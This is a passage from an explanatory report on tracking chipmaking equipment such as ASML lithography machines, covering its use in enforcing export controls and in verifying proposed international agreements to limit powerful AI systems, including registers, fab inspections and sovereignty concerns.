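Avellar and Grunewald would respond to an unreturned chip with an investigation or an on-site inspection. ASML could go further and withhold parts and service from a machine until an inspector had seen it, which would give an EUV customer a strong reason to cooperate. But this would also make ASML an enforcer, and customers might share less data with it. The Chinese government might also order a fab to refuse inspection, and ASML would then no longer be able to track the machine, as would happen under a service ban.

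Even friendly countries such as Taiwan and South Korea might object, on sovereignty grounds, to American or Dutch officials inspecting their most valuable fabs. Each government could instead inspect the fabs on its own territory and share only the machines' serial numbers, as long as the others trusted it to report missing machines.

### Using chipmaking equipment to verify agreements on AI

Some researchers want to track chipmaking equipment to help verify a possible international agreement to limit the most powerful AI systems. Under such an agreement, each government would want to know that no other country was secretly making the chips needed to build those systems. Equipment looks like a convenient place to start because only a few companies make advanced AI chips and only ASML makes EUV machines.

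The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would go furthest. Member countries could sell or transfer equipment for making AI chips, even to each other, only if a treaty body authorised and tracked the transaction. The body would normally refuse transfers to non-members. To do this, it would need a register very like ASML's and notice of every resale.

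*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists inspections inside fabs to check that they stay under a production limit or make only approved chip designs. Inspectors would need production records and probably some of the designs, which are among a chipmaker's most closely guarded secrets. The paper also lists shutting fabs down and confirming the shutdown with satellite images and electricity data, which would require much less access.

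Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, include tracking critical equipment and components in their plan for making a worldwide pause in AI training possible. They do not assume the political will or the technology for it already exists. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume strong political will and think inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres to count chips if governments let them in. Most of the other methods they review need years of research first.

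Equipment is a minor part of most of these plans. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and found that seven include a register of where AI chips are, three include fab inspections, and only two include export controls on fab equipment. One of the eight, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), is mainly about checking what chips are used for, partly through security features on the chips.

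There is good reason for this emphasis, because controls on equipment can limit the production of new chips but cannot locate existing ones, even with a perfect register of lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that there are 20.2 million advanced AI chips in the world, and that hundreds of thousands to millions of them have no known owner.

The register would also have to cover more than EUV machines, because SMIC makes AI chips with DUV machines alone. Inspectors would have to work out which DUV machines were making AI chips, and they may not be able to tell from a building's address. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, describes an overhead track that can carry wafers between two SMIC fabs. The United States restricts one building as an advanced fab but allows the other to import equipment for older types of chip. An inspector who visited only the unrestricted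 building could find every machine in its proper place and not see where the wafers went next.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect equipment tracking to become more useful later. They think a secret fab capable of making leading AI chips would be too large and complex to build today. If developers learn to build dangerous systems with less computing power, simpler fabs may be enough, and tracking would make those fabs harder to equip. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty problems.

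No government has adopted any of these schemes, and no treaty body has tracked a lithography machine. Some of the components exist separately, though. Governments license exports of the machines, and nuclear inspectors have decades of experience with seals, cameras and sampling. For chips, Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary location check has worked on Nvidia's H100. ASML, one chipmaker and the Dutch government could test an auditable register in a single fab without waiting for a treaty.

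Unlike export controls, an AI agreement could also give China a reason to admit inspectors. China might accept them if the agreement also sent inspectors, some of them Chinese, into fabs in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. Those governments and their chipmakers would then have to decide whether the assurance gained from inspections in China was worth admitting inspectors to their own fabs.
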